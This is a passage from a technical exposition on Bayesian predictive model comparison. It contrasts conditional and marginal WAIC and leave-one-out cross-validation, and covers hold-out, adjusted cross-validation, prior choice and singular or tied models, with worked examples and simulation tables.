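- Conditional: p(yᵢ | θᵢ)
- Marginal: p(yᵢ | μ, τ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ | μ, τ) dθᵢ

For school i, the marginal likelihood is normal with mean μ and variance τ² + σᵢ². It still depends on μ and τ, unlike the marginal likelihood in Bayes factors, which averages over every parameter. The marginal likelihood and the likelihood conditional on the school effects give the same posterior for μ and τ but different values of WAIC.

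Conditional WAIC uses p(yᵢ | θᵢ) in the training loss and the penalty, and it estimates the loss for new measurements on the units in the data. Marginal WAIC uses p(yᵢ | μ, τ) and estimates the loss for new units. For the eight schools at a factor of 4, Merkle and colleagues obtained a marginal WAIC of 85.5, very close to the 86.0 of exact LOO. The 68.7 was the conditional WAIC. WAIC's failure on these data therefore came from the software's use of the conditional likelihood, not from the WAIC formula.

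When each unit has a single observation, exact LOO has the same value whether we start from the conditional or the marginal likelihood, because leaving out yᵢ turns unit i into a new unit, as in the simple model. Merkle and colleagues credit this result to Millar (2018). They conclude that conditional WAIC has no clear justification as an approximation to LOO in this case.

Millar also explained why the theory that makes WAIC and LOO equivalent does not cover the conditional version. Each observation depends on its own θᵢ, so the observations do not have the same distribution, and the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. The gap between WAIC and LOO closes as the posterior narrows, but a thousand more schools would narrow the posterior only for μ and τ and would add almost no information about the first school's effect.

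Both Millar and Li, Qiu and Feng (2016) therefore proposed integrating out the unit effects before computing WAIC. Merkle and colleagues extended the method to units with several observations. Integrating out a shared unit effect makes these observations dependent, so the formula needs one joint density per unit, and treating them as separate data points can mislead. Hug and Paciorek (2021), in *A numerically stable online implementation and exploration of WAIC*, find that marginal WAIC depends on how the analyst groups the observations, and that some groupings can make it choose the wrong model. For some models no grouping works. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* gives the example of test data with effects for both people and questions, where every answer shares an effect with many others.

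The choice between marginal and conditional likelihood can reverse a model comparison. Merkle and colleagues fitted nine versions of a model with one latent ability per student to the test scores of 295 Dutch students. The version with equal intercepts and average abilities across experimental conditions had the lowest marginal DIC and one of the highest conditional DICs.

Users often do not know whether their criterion is conditional or marginal. *Nuances of Information Criteria for Bayesian Psychometric Models* (Merkle, 2026) reports that the R package brms and nearly all hand-written models in Stan or JAGS give conditional criteria, while the package blavaan gives marginal ones. The effective number of parameters offers a quick check. If it is close to the number of ordinary parameters, the likelihood is probably marginal, and if it is close to the number of observations, the likelihood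 is probably conditional.

### Roaches in 262 apartments

The unit effects in the schools model have a natural meaning, but in models of counts, analysts often add them because the simpler model is visibly wrong. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, while real counts usually vary more, which is called overdispersion.

*Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison* (Vehtari, 2017, revised 2026) is a case study that analyzes data on pest control in 262 apartments. The outcome is the number of roaches caught in traps, and the inputs are the number before treatment, whether the apartment received the treatment and whether the building is only for elderly residents. The simplest model is a Poisson regression with four coefficients. A negative binomial regression adds a parameter for the extra variation. The third model is a Poisson regression with a normally distributed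 effect for each apartment added to the log rate.

The table gives the estimates on the elpd scale, where higher is better.

| Model and computation | elpd | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | −5,477.7 | 273.8 |
| Negative binomial | −882.0 | 8.5 |
| Poisson with apartment effects, conditional PSIS-LOO | −629.6 | 165.1 |
| Poisson with apartment effects, integrated PSIS-LOO | −878.4 | 4.8 |

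The plain Poisson model is badly wrong, as shown by an effective number of parameters almost 70 times the real one. For the model with apartment effects, conditional PSIS-LOO suggests a lead of about 250 over the negative binomial model, but this figure is unreliable because only 60 of the 262 Pareto k values were below 0.7. Ten-fold cross-validation, which refits the model, estimates the lead at 1.7 (standard error 6.5), while conditional WAIC estimates it at 309.5 (standard error 18.3).

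The integrated version in the last row averages over each apartment's effect numerically and uses importance sampling only for the shared parameters. It gave no warnings, and its lead over the negative binomial model was 3.6 (standard error 7.6), in line with ten-fold cross-validation. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) develops the same idea for a wider class of models.

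Conditional PSIS-LOO and conditional WAIC give similar numbers here, but for different reasons. PSIS-LOO is meant to estimate the loss for a new apartment but fails, because draws from the full posterior hardly cover the values that an apartment's effect could take if its count were unknown. WAIC estimates the loss for another count in the same apartment. Conditional WAIC is not a fair basis for comparing these two models, since a negative binomial distribution is a Poisson distribution with a gamma-distributed effect for each observation integrated out. The lead of 309.5 comes largely from scoring one model conditionally and the other marginally.

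Neither model of the roach data is correct. Vehtari added a component for apartments with no roaches to the negative binomial model, which improved the elpd by 22.9 with a standard error of 6.9. This difference in predictive loss is real, but it is less than a tenth of the spurious one.

### When the extra variation does not persist

Conditional WAIC also depends on an assumption that we cannot test with one count per apartment. A model with apartment effects assumes that the extra variation comes from lasting differences between apartments, but the variation may instead be different each time someone sets the traps.

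A model might give each unit a Poisson distribution whose rate follows an exponential distribution with mean 4. The counts then have a geometric distribution, p(y) = 0.2 × 0.8^y, with mean 4 and variance 20. With one count per unit, the data have exactly the same distribution whether each unit truly keeps its rate, as the model assumes, or every count has a newly drawn rate, even when it comes from the same unit.

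| Average loss | Units keep their rates | New rate for every count |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional WAIC | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| New count on the same unit | 2.06 | 3.45 |
| Exact LOO and marginal WAIC | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| New unit | 2.50 | 2.50 |

If the rates persist, conditional WAIC is nearly right. Otherwise, conditional WAIC is too low by 1.36, and the model predicts a second count about as badly as a Poisson distribution with mean 4, whose loss is 3.47. Adding more units does not help tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in repeated counts. The marginal estimates are right in both cases.

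This is a case of true misspecification, like the heavy reading on the spring, where one observation was not enough to distinguish a curved response from noise. The problem is less severe for the schools, because each school's experiment provides a standard error based on many pupils.

The example also explains why so many apartments had a high k. With the conditional likelihood, the true k for a count y in this model is 0.8 or y/(1 + y), whichever is larger. The true k is therefore above the usual limit of 0.7 for every observation, even in the first column, where the model is correct.

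### Repeated counts when every candidate is wrong

Ariyo, Lesaffre and colleagues, in *Bayesian model selection for longitudinal count data*, tested both versions of the criteria on candidate models that were all wrong. They based their simulations on an epilepsy drug trial in which patients recorded their seizures each week. For each setting, they generated 300 data sets from a Poisson model with an effect for each patient, and multiplied the rate of each count by a gamma-distributed factor. None of the candidates included this factor.

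In one set of comparisons, the candidate models differed in their covariates. Model B had the correct ones, model A lacked one, and model C had one too many. In the other set, they differed in their patient effects. Model B correctly had one effect per patient, model A had none, and model C also let the trend over time vary between patients. The table shows how often each criterion selected B. The LOO figures use raw importance weights, without Pareto smoothing.

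| Times B chosen, out of 300 | Covariates, low overdispersion | Covariates, high overdispersion | Patient effects, low overdispersion | Patient effects, high overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional WAIC | 83 | 69 | 39 | 35 |
| Conditional LOO | 83 | 67 | 46 | 36 |
| Marginal WAIC | 221 | 180 | 149 | 136 |
| Marginal LOO | 230 | 183 | 137 | 130 |

The conditional criteria selected the largest model, C, in about half to two thirds of the data sets. The marginal criteria selected B most often, but less often as overdispersion increased. WAIC and LOO hardly differed within either version, so the choice of likelihood mattered far more than the choice of estimator.

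The study counted how often models were chosen but did not measure predictive loss, and B need not be the best predictor. The first two columns are good evidence against the conditional criteria, because an unnecessary covariate can only add noise. The last two columns are weaker evidence, because a varying trend could absorb some of the variation that all the candidates ignore.

On the data from the real trial, with 89 patients, the same model was best by both conditional and marginal WAIC. But adding a gamma-distributed factor for every count, to allow for extra variation, lowered conditional WAIC by 1,675 and marginal WAIC by only 188, on the scale with the factor of −2.

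Marginal criteria are also hard to compute, because the integral over the unit effects seldom has a closed form. Ariyo and colleagues first approximated it with random draws from the distribution of the patient effects. With 500 patients and 10 counts each, marginal WAIC based on these draws chose the generating model in 2.7% of data sets, compared with 46.7% when they drew the effects from a distribution closer to the posterior. For one fitted model of questionnaire answers from 1,018 people, Merkle compared crude and accurate approximations of the integral. The PSIS-LOO values could differ by ten standard errors or more, so integration error alone could look like a clear difference between models.

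Merkle also fitted a wrong model to nested data, using the marginal likelihood. Each simulated data set had 200 groups of 50 people with four measurements each, and the within-group covariance matrix was up to four times as large in half of the groups as in the others. The fitted model had 20 parameters and assumed the same matrix in every group. The DIC penalty stayed near 20 however much the groups differed, while the effective number of parameters from PSIS-LOO rose as the difference grew. Every Pareto k remained in the good range.

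Merkle compares this to the rescaled schools, where data from one group give little information about another. The trace formula for regular misspecified models explains it more directly. The single fitted covariance matrix is too large for half of the groups and too small for the rest, so the gradients of the log-likelihood vary more between groups than the model implies. LOO reflects this extra variation but DIC does not, as in the normal model with the wrong variance.

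## Neural networks and matrix factorisation: WAIC and leave-one-out against hold-out validation

The models in the last case had a separate parameter for every observation. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, but it is singular, like the waiting-time model with its mean written as a product ab. Matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers by the product of two thinner tables, is also singular. Practitioners usually judge such models by hold-out validation. Watanabe ran simulations comparing hold-out with WAIC and LOO, but the fitted model always contained the true process, so the simulations test the effect of singularity, not of misspecification. Theory gives some answers for wrong models that are regular, and the normal model with the wrong variance illustrates them.

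### Three hidden units fitted to data from one

A hidden unit takes the inputs x, computes tanh(b·x) and multiplies the result by a vector a. In a 2010 experiment, Watanabe generated three outcomes from three inputs with a single unit plus normal noise, and fitted a model with three units and the correct noise level. The model has 18 weights, six per unit, and two of its units are redundant. A redundant unit contributes nothing if either a or b is zero, whatever the other is. Units with the same b are also equivalent to a single unit with that b whenever their a vectors add up to its a.

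For each of 100 data sets of 200 observations, Watanabe took 2,000 draws from the posterior. LOO came from raw importance weights, because 200 refits per data set would have been too slow. The target was the excess loss, G − L0. LOO and WAIC estimate G itself, so Watanabe subtracted from each the loss of the best density p₀ on the same data:

L̂0 = −(1/n) Σ log p₀(yᵢ)

Outside a simulation nobody knows this sample version of L0.

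| 100 data sets, n = 200 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True excess loss, G − L0 | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Training loss minus L̂0 | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| LOO minus L̂0 | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| WAIC minus L̂0 | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| True excess plus LOO's estimate of it | 0.0562 | 0.0071 |

A regular model with 18 parameters would have an average excess loss of 9/200 = 0.045. The network's was lower, and Watanabe estimated its learning coefficient λ at 5.6, compared with 9 for the regular model. The prior probability of parameter values whose loss is within ε of L0 shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. Redundant units leave many more weight settings close to the best loss, which lowers λ.

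LOO and WAIC were both right on average, and their correlation with each other was 0.996. But LOO's correlation with the true excess loss was −0.854, and WAIC's was −0.873. These figures imply a root mean square difference of 0.025 between LOO's estimate and the true excess loss, about as large as the average excess loss.

The usual form of DIC failed, with an average of −35, because it evaluates the network at the posterior mean of the weights. Changing the sign of both a and b leaves a unit's output unchanged, so opposite weights are equally probable, and their average can be a network that fits the data badly.

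### Why the estimate is low when the loss is high

The negative correlation follows from a theorem in the same paper:

(G − L0) + (C − L̂0) = 2λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n

WAIC satisfies the same equation. For the network, the constant 2λ/n is 0.056, and the last row of the table shows that the sum varied much less than either of its parts. The theorem also covers wrong models that satisfy the assumptions under which WAIC and LOO agree.

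The waiting times showed why the two move in opposite directions, and the normal model with variance 1 gives the sizes. Let the true process have mean m and variance v, and let e = ȳ − m be the error of the sample mean. This error adds e²/2 to the loss on new data and takes e²/2 off the average loss on the data in hand. LOO corrects for the second effect, but only by v/(2n), the average value of e²/2. Up to terms smaller than 1/n,

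G − L0 = 1/(2n) + ½(e² − v/n)

C − L̂0 = 1/(2n) − ½(e² − v/n)

The squared error of the sample mean has a plus sign in one expression and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels when they are added. The sum is 1/n, which is 2λ/n for a model with one parameter.

| n = 50, v = 4 | Sample mean exactly right | Off by one standard error | Off by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True excess loss | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
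| LOO's estimate of it | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Misspecification makes this worse, because the fluctuating term is proportional to v while the average excess loss stays at 1/(2n). For normal data with v = 1, LOO's estimate of the excess loss has a root mean square error of 0.028. With v = 4 the error is 0.11, about eleven times the average excess loss.

An analyst sees C but not C − L̂0. In the normal model, C depends on the data only through their variance around ȳ, which is independent of ȳ when the data are normal. The correlation between C and the loss of the particular fit is then zero instead of negative, so LOO contains no information about whether this sample mean is a good one. Bates and colleagues found much the same for least squares.

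The negative correlation returns when the models being compared share the same L̂0. Suppose that the true mean is 0 and the true variance is 1, and that one model fixes the mean at 0 while the other estimates it. Both models contain the truth, so L̂0 cancels from the difference. LOO selects the larger model when e² exceeds 2/n, which happens in 16% of samples. In those samples the larger model's excess loss averages 3.6 times its usual value, so LOO adds the unnecessary parameter when its estimate is poor. Watanabe concludes more generally that minimising cross-validation lowers the loss on average but does not guarantee the lowest loss for a given data set.

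### Matrix factorisation with half the data held out

In the paper on unknown information sources, Watanabe proposes a remedy and tests it on matrix factorisation. Each observation is the true 8 × 8 matrix plus normal noise with variance 1 in every entry. The true matrix has rank 2, meaning that it is the product of an 8 × 2 and a 2 × 8 matrix. The fitted models have rank 2 or rank 6, and both use the correct noise variance and wide priors. For each rank, the test used 200 simulated data sets of 200 observations.

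The proposed estimator, adjusted cross-validation, fits the model to a part of the data of size n₁ and leaves out the other n₂ observations. It then takes a weighted average of LOO within the first part and the hold-out loss on the second:

A = (n₁/n) C₁ + (n₂/n) H

Each observation is scored once, by a fit that did not include it. Here n₁ and n₂ were both 100. A fit to 100 observations has about twice the excess loss of a fit to 200, so Watanabe subtracted L̂0 from A and halved the result, and did the same with the hold-out estimate.

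| Excess loss, n = 200 | Rank 2: mean | Rank 2: error | Rank 2: error from regular theory | Rank 6: mean | Rank 6: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.071 | | | 0.117 | |
| LOO | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.118 | 0.049 |
| WAIC | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.118 | 0.049 |
| Adjusted cross-validation | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Hold-out | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
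| AIC | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.150 | 0.062 |

The errors are root mean square differences from the true excess loss of the fit to all 200 observations. At rank 6, AIC is too high because it counts 60 free parameters, which corresponds to λ = 30, but λ is 24. WAIC and LOO are indistinguishable at both ranks. Hold-out is less accurate than both, and the adjusted estimator is the most accurate.

The column of theoretical errors comes from the normal-mean argument. It applies at rank 2 because that model becomes regular, with 28 parameters, once the redundant ways of writing the product are removed. Let each half have n/2 observations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two half-sample means. To leading order,

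C₁ − L̂0₁ = 1/n − ½(e₁² − 2v/n)

H − L̂0₂ = 1/n + ½(e₁² − 2v/n) − e₁e₂

where L̂0₁ and L̂0₂ are the values of L̂0 on the two halves. The square e₁² lowers LOO on the first half and raises the hold-out loss on the second, so it disappears from their average. Halving that average gives an estimated excess loss of 1/(2n) − e₁e₂/4. Its variance is v²/(4n²), because the two errors are independent, whereas the variance of LOO's estimate is v²/(2n²). For a regular model with more parameters, Watanabe shows that the trace of (IJ⁻¹)², the square of the matrix in Takeuchi's criterion, takes the place of v². The variance is smallest when the halves are equal, and it is then half that of LOO. For singular models such as the rank-6 fit, the comparison has no proof yet.

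The error in the table falls by less than this suggests, from 0.037 to 0.031. Watanabe points out that the adjusted estimate is not inversely correlated with the loss of the fit to the first half. It is still inversely correlated with the loss of the fit to all the data, because the error of the full sample mean is (e₁ + e₂)/2, so the true excess loss contains +e₁e₂/4, while the adjusted estimate contains −e₁e₂/4. The correlation is −0.71, compared with −1 to leading order for LOO.

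Guessing the average excess loss, λ/n, every time would have been more accurate than any estimator in the table. The errors would have had a standard deviation of only 0.019 at rank 2 and 0.025 at rank 6, because that is how much the true excess loss varied. In a regular model λ/n is d/(2n), which can be calculated without looking at the data. Watanabe remarks that, if n is large, splitting the data into more and more parts could reduce the variance of the adjusted estimate without limit. In that limit the estimate becomes the constant λ/n, so it estimates the average excess loss well but gives no information about the particular fit.

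### When the best attainable loss is unknown

Every figure in that table depends on knowing L̂0. Someone who knew both L̂0 and λ would not need to split the data, because the theorem gives the excess loss of the particular fit as 2λ/n − (C − L̂0).

If every candidate model contains the truth, comparing them does not require L̂0. They all have the same p₀, the true density, so L̂0 is the same for every model and cancels. Halving the differences does not change the models' order either, and A has the advantage of a smaller variance.

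Wrong models have different best densities and so different values of L̂0, which makes the rescaling impossible. Halving the whole difference between two values of A also halves the difference in L0, which should stay as it is. Without rescaling, A estimates the predictive loss of a fit to half the data. Suppose the true mean is 0.17, and compare a model that fixes the mean at 0 with one that estimates it from 50 observations. Fixing the mean adds 0.17²/2 = 0.0145 to the predictive loss and estimating it adds 0.0099, so the larger model predicts better on average. With 25 observations in each half, the adjusted estimator gives an average increase of 0.0200 for estimating the mean, which favours the smaller model. LOO gives an increase of 0.0101, which favours the larger one.

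The reduction in variance also disappears. The next table again uses the model with an assumed variance of 1 and normal data with a variance of 4.

| Root mean square error, n = 50 | Excess loss, L̂0 known | Loss itself, L̂0 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| LOO and WAIC | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Adjusted, 25 and 25 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Hold-out, 25 and 25 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| The constant 1/(2n) | 0.06 | not available |

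In the first column, the theoretical gain holds even though the model is wrong, and the ratios between the methods are nearly the same as in the matrix experiment. In the second column, the sampling variation in L̂0 is much larger than the variation the adjustment can remove. The same would be true of the matrix data if the analyst had to estimate the loss itself. The loss of one 8 × 8 observation has a standard deviation of 5.7, so L̂0 has a standard deviation of 0.40 with 200 observations and 0.57 with 100.

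Hold-out has the highest variance because it scores only half of the data. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) trace the variance of any cross-validation scheme to the weight each observation receives in scoring and in training. In K-fold cross-validation and LOO, every observation has weight 1/n in both roles. In a single split into halves, half of the observations have a scoring weight of 2/n and the rest have none, which doubles the variance due to the scored losses. Averaging over S random splits reduces the factor to 1 + 1/S, so with ten splits this variance is still a tenth higher than under a balanced scheme. They also prove that to first order the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K, and that LOO has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme under reasonable conditions on the model.

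This theory covers some wrong models in the matrix experiment but not others. If the noise in each entry had variance 4 while the rank-2 model still assumed 1, the average excess loss would stay at 0.07. Even with L̂0 known, the errors would be four times as large, at about 0.15 for LOO, 0.12 for the adjusted estimator and 0.17 for hold-out. The theorem would not apply to a rank-1 model, because it assumes that all the best parameter values give the same forecast. The true matrix has two equally strong components, so infinitely many rank-1 matrices are equally close to it, and they give different forecasts.

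### Choosing a prior from twenty observations

When the model is fixed and only the prior varies, L̂0 is not a problem, because neither L0 nor L̂0 depends on the prior. In a regular model, the excess loss of order 1/n is also the same for every smooth prior. The remaining differences between priors are of order 1/n², and WAIC and LOO still agree at that order.

In the paper on predictive prior design, Watanabe proved that, for regular models that may be wrong, replacing one prior by another changes LOO and WAIC by the same amount, M/n², up to terms of order n⁻³. M depends on the derivatives of the log-likelihood and of the log ratio of the two priors. The average generalisation loss changes by the same expression, with M evaluated at the best parameter value instead of the estimate. The prior that minimises LOO or WAIC therefore approaches the one that minimises the average loss as the sample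 size n grows.

The loss of the particular fit changes by a larger amount, of order n^(−3/2), because a prior pulls the estimate in some direction. Whether the pull helps depends on which side of the best value the estimate lies, and we cannot tell which side from the data.

Many Bayesians choose a prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, which can select a different prior from LOO. One of Watanabe's examples is a normal model with unknown mean and unknown precision (the inverse of the variance), fitted to standard normal data. The prior for the precision is exponential with mean 2/a, and given the precision, the prior for the mean is normal around 0 with the same precision. As n grows, the a that maximises the marginal likelihood tends to 2, while the a selected by LOO tends to 5. Watanabe gives the LOO limit as 4 because his formula uses an exponent that is too small by one half.

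The example extends to a wrong model. If the true distribution has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, the limit of a under LOO is κ + 2, which also minimises the average loss. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, κ is 6 and the limit is 8. A larger a widens the forecast, which suits heavy tails. The limit under the marginal likelihood is still 2, because it depends only on the variance.

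Watanabe later tested the methods on a small sample, this time including hold-out. The data were 20 points from a quadratic curve with normal noise, and the model was a quadratic regression with unknown noise variance. The prior contained the precision to the power b − 1, and the candidates for b ran from −3 to 6.5 in steps of 0.5. The best value on average was 0.5, which makes the prior improper (its integral is infinite).

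| 200 data sets, n = 20 | Average b chosen | Root mean square distance from 0.5 | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.117 |
| WAIC | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.116 |
| Adjusted cross-validation | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.119 |
| Hold-out | 1.96 | 3.02 | 0.143 |
| Marginal likelihood | 2.23 | 1.75 | 0.125 |

WAIC and LOO made the best choices, and hold-out clearly made the worst. Hold-out's choices were scattered over much of the range, with a standard deviation of 2.65. As Watanabe expected, the adjusted estimator lost the advantage it had on matrix factorisation, because the variance it reduces is in the order 1/n terms, which all the priors share. The marginal likelihood cannot be used with improper priors, so the smallest value it could choose was 2, and its choices were seldom far from that. The differences in loss between LOO, WAIC and the adjusted estimator were well within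 the simulation error of about 0.006.

### Larger networks

Watanabe's network had 18 weights, but for networks trained on large data sets, LOO takes too much computation, so researchers use hold-out instead. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) explains that LOO on 1.2 million training images would need 1.2 million training runs. The paper also gives the error of hold-out as order 1/√n and that of LOO as order 1/n, but this comparison overstates LOO's advantage. As an estimate of the loss itself, LOO also has an error of order 1/√n, because it contains L̂0. Its advantage over hold-out is a constant factor, and with a million images both errors are small.

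WAIC needs only one fit, but it also needs draws from the posterior, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, show that the WAIC penalty still describes the gap between training loss and true loss in some models with more parameters than observations, where the standard theory does not apply. They approximate the penalty with a noisy form of gradient descent that needs only first derivatives. They tested this approximation on linear regressions and on neural networks with more than a thousand parameters.

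Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed WAIC and PSIS-LOO for networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. The data came from the curve x² sin(10x) with normal noise added. No finite network of this kind reproduces that curve exactly, although a wide one comes very close. They fitted the networks to 370 points and compared the estimates with the squared error on 130 points outside the range of the training inputs. Networks with a higher estimated elpd tended to have a smaller error. The plots for WAIC and LOO were almost identical, even though some Pareto k values were high enough to trigger warnings.

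This is evidence that the two estimators agree, but only weak evidence that either is accurate. Both estimate log loss at inputs from the same source as the training data, while the test measured squared error at inputs from a different region. There was also no hold-out estimate for comparison. Some of the fits replaced the posterior with a normal approximation that treats the weights as independent. The formulas for LOO from a single fit assume draws from the actual posterior, so for those fits neither number estimates what refitting would give. With wide layers of sigmoid units, the approximation ignored the data altogether.

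Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used the WAIC penalty without the training loss. They trained many image classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and looked for measures that identify the networks whose accuracy drops least between the training images and artificially corrupted test images. They scored each measure by its regret, which runs from 0 for picking the best network in a set to 1 for picking the worst. Accuracy on held-out clean images had a regret of 0.18, and the penalties of AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC averaged 0.24. Log loss on the held-out images had a regret of 0.44, no better than the 0.39 of a random choice. This does not count against hold-out as an estimate of log loss, because the target was the drop in accuracy on corrupted images, which can be very small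 for a network that is inaccurate on every kind of image.

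## Two equally good wrong models: where the theory behind WAIC no longer applies

Watanabe's theorems did not cover the rank-1 matrix model because its best parameter values give different forecasts. A much smaller model has the same property when the data come from N(0, 1). It allows only two distributions, N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), each with prior probability ½. Both miss the true mean by 1, so they have the same loss, L0 = ½ log(2π) + 1 = 1.919, and neither is better however much data we collect.

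### The finite-variance condition

Of the four assumptions listed for the normal model, the last one fails here. Watanabe requires a constant c > 0 such that, for every θ with a loss close to L0,

E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

Here f = log p₀(x) − log p(x | θ), and its mean is the extra loss of θ. θ fits a sample of n observations better than p₀ does when the sum of f over the observations is negative. This sum has mean k = nE[f] and a standard deviation of at most √(nE[f²]), which under the condition is at most √(k/c). When k is large, the standard deviation is therefore much smaller than the mean, and θ almost never fits better than p₀. Without the condition, the standard deviation can be much larger than the mean.

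The condition holds whenever the model contains the truth. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) explains why. In that case q = p₀, and because the true density and the model density both integrate to one, E[f] equals the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1. For small f this is about f²/2, so c is close to ½. Regular wrong models, such as the normal model above, also satisfy the condition.

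In the two-point model, take p₀ to be either distribution. For the other one, f is 2x or −2x, with mean 0 and mean square 4, so no positive c satisfies E[f] ≥ c E[f²]. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, show that the condition fails in every model with two different best distributions. Their losses are equal, so E[f] between them is 0, but E[f²] is positive because the distributions differ.

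### One hundred observations and two candidates

Let S be the sum of the data. Each observation x multiplies the odds of N(1, 1) against N(−1, 1) by e^(2x), so the posterior probability of N(1, 1) is e^S/(e^S + e^(−S)). This is 0.5 at S = 0 and 0.9975 at S = 3. The loss of the fitted model on an observation x is

½ log(2π) + ½ + x²/2 − log cosh(S + x) + log cosh(S)

Averaging this over new observations gives G, and averaging it over the data gives the training loss T. LOO and WAIC add a correction for each observation:

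- LOO: log cosh(S − x) + log cosh(S + x) − 2 log cosh(S)
- WAIC: x²/cosh²(S)

The next table gives the average losses over samples of size 100 that have a particular S, and over all samples. The standard deviation of S is 10.

| Loss minus L0, n = 100 | S = 0 | S = ±1 | S = ±3 | S = ±10 | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss G | −0.375 | −0.229 | −0.013 | 0.000 | −0.040 |
| Training loss T | −0.377 | −0.238 | −0.047 | −0.100 | −0.118 |
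| LOO | 0.367 | 0.217 | −0.021 | −0.100 | −0.040 |
| WAIC | 0.613 | 0.178 | −0.037 | −0.100 | −0.040 |

When the observations sum to zero (S = 0), the forecast is an equal mixture of the two distributions. It is centred on the true mean, and its loss is 0.37 below that of either distribution and only 0.13 above the entropy of the truth. The training loss is almost exactly right, but LOO and WAIC add about 0.75 and 1.0 to it. When LOO omits an observation x, the others sum to −x, so the refit favours the distribution on the other side of zero from x. If x is 2, the refit gives N(−1, 1) a probability of 0.98. The WAIC correction is large because the log-likelihood of x differs by 2x between two equally probable distributions.

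Most samples look like the column for S = ±10. The posterior is concentrated on the distribution nearer the sample mean, and removing one observation does not change this, so LOO equals the training loss. The WAIC correction is also practically zero. The selected distribution fits these data better than new data, by about |S|/n, and neither estimator corrects for this. In the 76% of samples where |S| exceeds 3, both corrections average less than 0.03.

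Averaged over all samples, however, WAIC and LOO both estimate G accurately. The LOO and WAIC corrections for an observation x both integrate to 2x² over S. The density of S near zero is about 1/√(2πn), and x² averages 1, so both corrections average about √(2/(πn)), or 0.080 at n = 100. The training loss is too low by almost the same amount. The mean of WAIC is within 0.00001 of the mean of G, and the mean of LOO is within 0.0002. For LOO, this agreement follows from E[Cₙ] = E[Gₙ₋₁], which holds for any model. Watanabe's theorem does not guarantee it for WAIC here.

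Measured against the loss of the particular fit, the root mean square error is about 0.12 for the uncorrected training loss, 0.23 for LOO and 0.26 for WAIC. As n grows, the proportion of balanced samples falls like 1/√n, but the errors of LOO and WAIC in those samples stay the same size. Their root mean square errors therefore shrink only like n^(−1/4), while that of the training loss shrinks like n^(−1/2).

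LOO and WAIC also lose their usual agreement. The cumulant argument needs a posterior that narrows as data accumulate, but at S = 0 this posterior has not narrowed at all, and the two estimates differ by 0.25 however large n is. WAIC's effective number of parameters should approach a constant, but it averages √(2n/π), about 8 for 100 observations, even though the model only chooses between two distributions.

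Balanced samples produce a warning, because at S = 0 the posterior variance of the log-likelihood is x², which exceeds the limit of 0.4 for about half of the observations. In unbalanced samples, all the variances are close to zero and LOO and WAIC agree to many decimal places, so neither check reveals a problem. The optimism in these samples is moderate compared with the usual standard error of LOO, about 0.12, but it always has the same sign.

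Hold-out validation avoids the optimism because the test observations are not used to choose between the distributions. A fit to 50 observations usually selects one of them, and the other 50 give an unbiased estimate of its loss, with a standard deviation of √(1.5/50) = 0.17. Refitting to all 100 observations may reverse the choice, but both distributions have loss L0.

### One best distribution can also break the condition

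A model with a single best parameter value can also violate the condition. Watanabe constructs one in his paper on the renormalizable condition. The observations are points in the plane, normally distributed around the origin with variance 1 in each direction. The model has the right variances but puts the mean at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from this mean to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so the loss exceeds its minimum by a⁴/2 and the best value is a = 0.

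Near a = 0, the possible means lie almost on a circle around the true mean. Moving along the circle changes the forecast but hardly changes the expected loss. The mean of f is a⁴/2 and its mean square is about a², so the ratio of the mean to the mean square goes to zero as a does. Sampling noise then moves the estimate of a away from 0 by an amount of order n^(−1/6), instead of the usual n^(−1/2).

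The average of G in this model is below L0 by an amount of order n^(−2/3), which is larger than the usual 1/n. The effective number of parameters grows like n^(1/3), although the model has one parameter. Watanabe shows that the averages of G and WAIC still agree up to terms smaller than n^(−2/3). He leaves open how the estimates behave on individual samples. The width of the posterior for a shrinks like n^(−1/3), so the cumulant argument suggests that LOO and WAIC still approach each other, but more slowly than in the ordinary case.

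The paper calls a pair of truth and model renormalizable, a term from physics, if, near p₀, the extra loss is at least a positive constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀ to the model's density. In this example the divergence is about a²/2, so no positive constant works.

### Several best distributions

Nagayasu and Watanabe studied ties in general, assuming that the condition holds around each of the best distributions separately. They derive the average of the negative log marginal likelihood, and from it the average of G, provided that G has an expansion in powers of n:

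E[G] = L0 − μ/(2√n) + smaller terms

For two best distributions, μ = √(Var[log p₁ − log p₂]/(2π)), where the variance is taken under the true process. In the two-point model the variance is 4, so μ is 0.80, and for n = 100 the formula gives an average G that is 0.0399 below L0. The exact difference is 0.0396.

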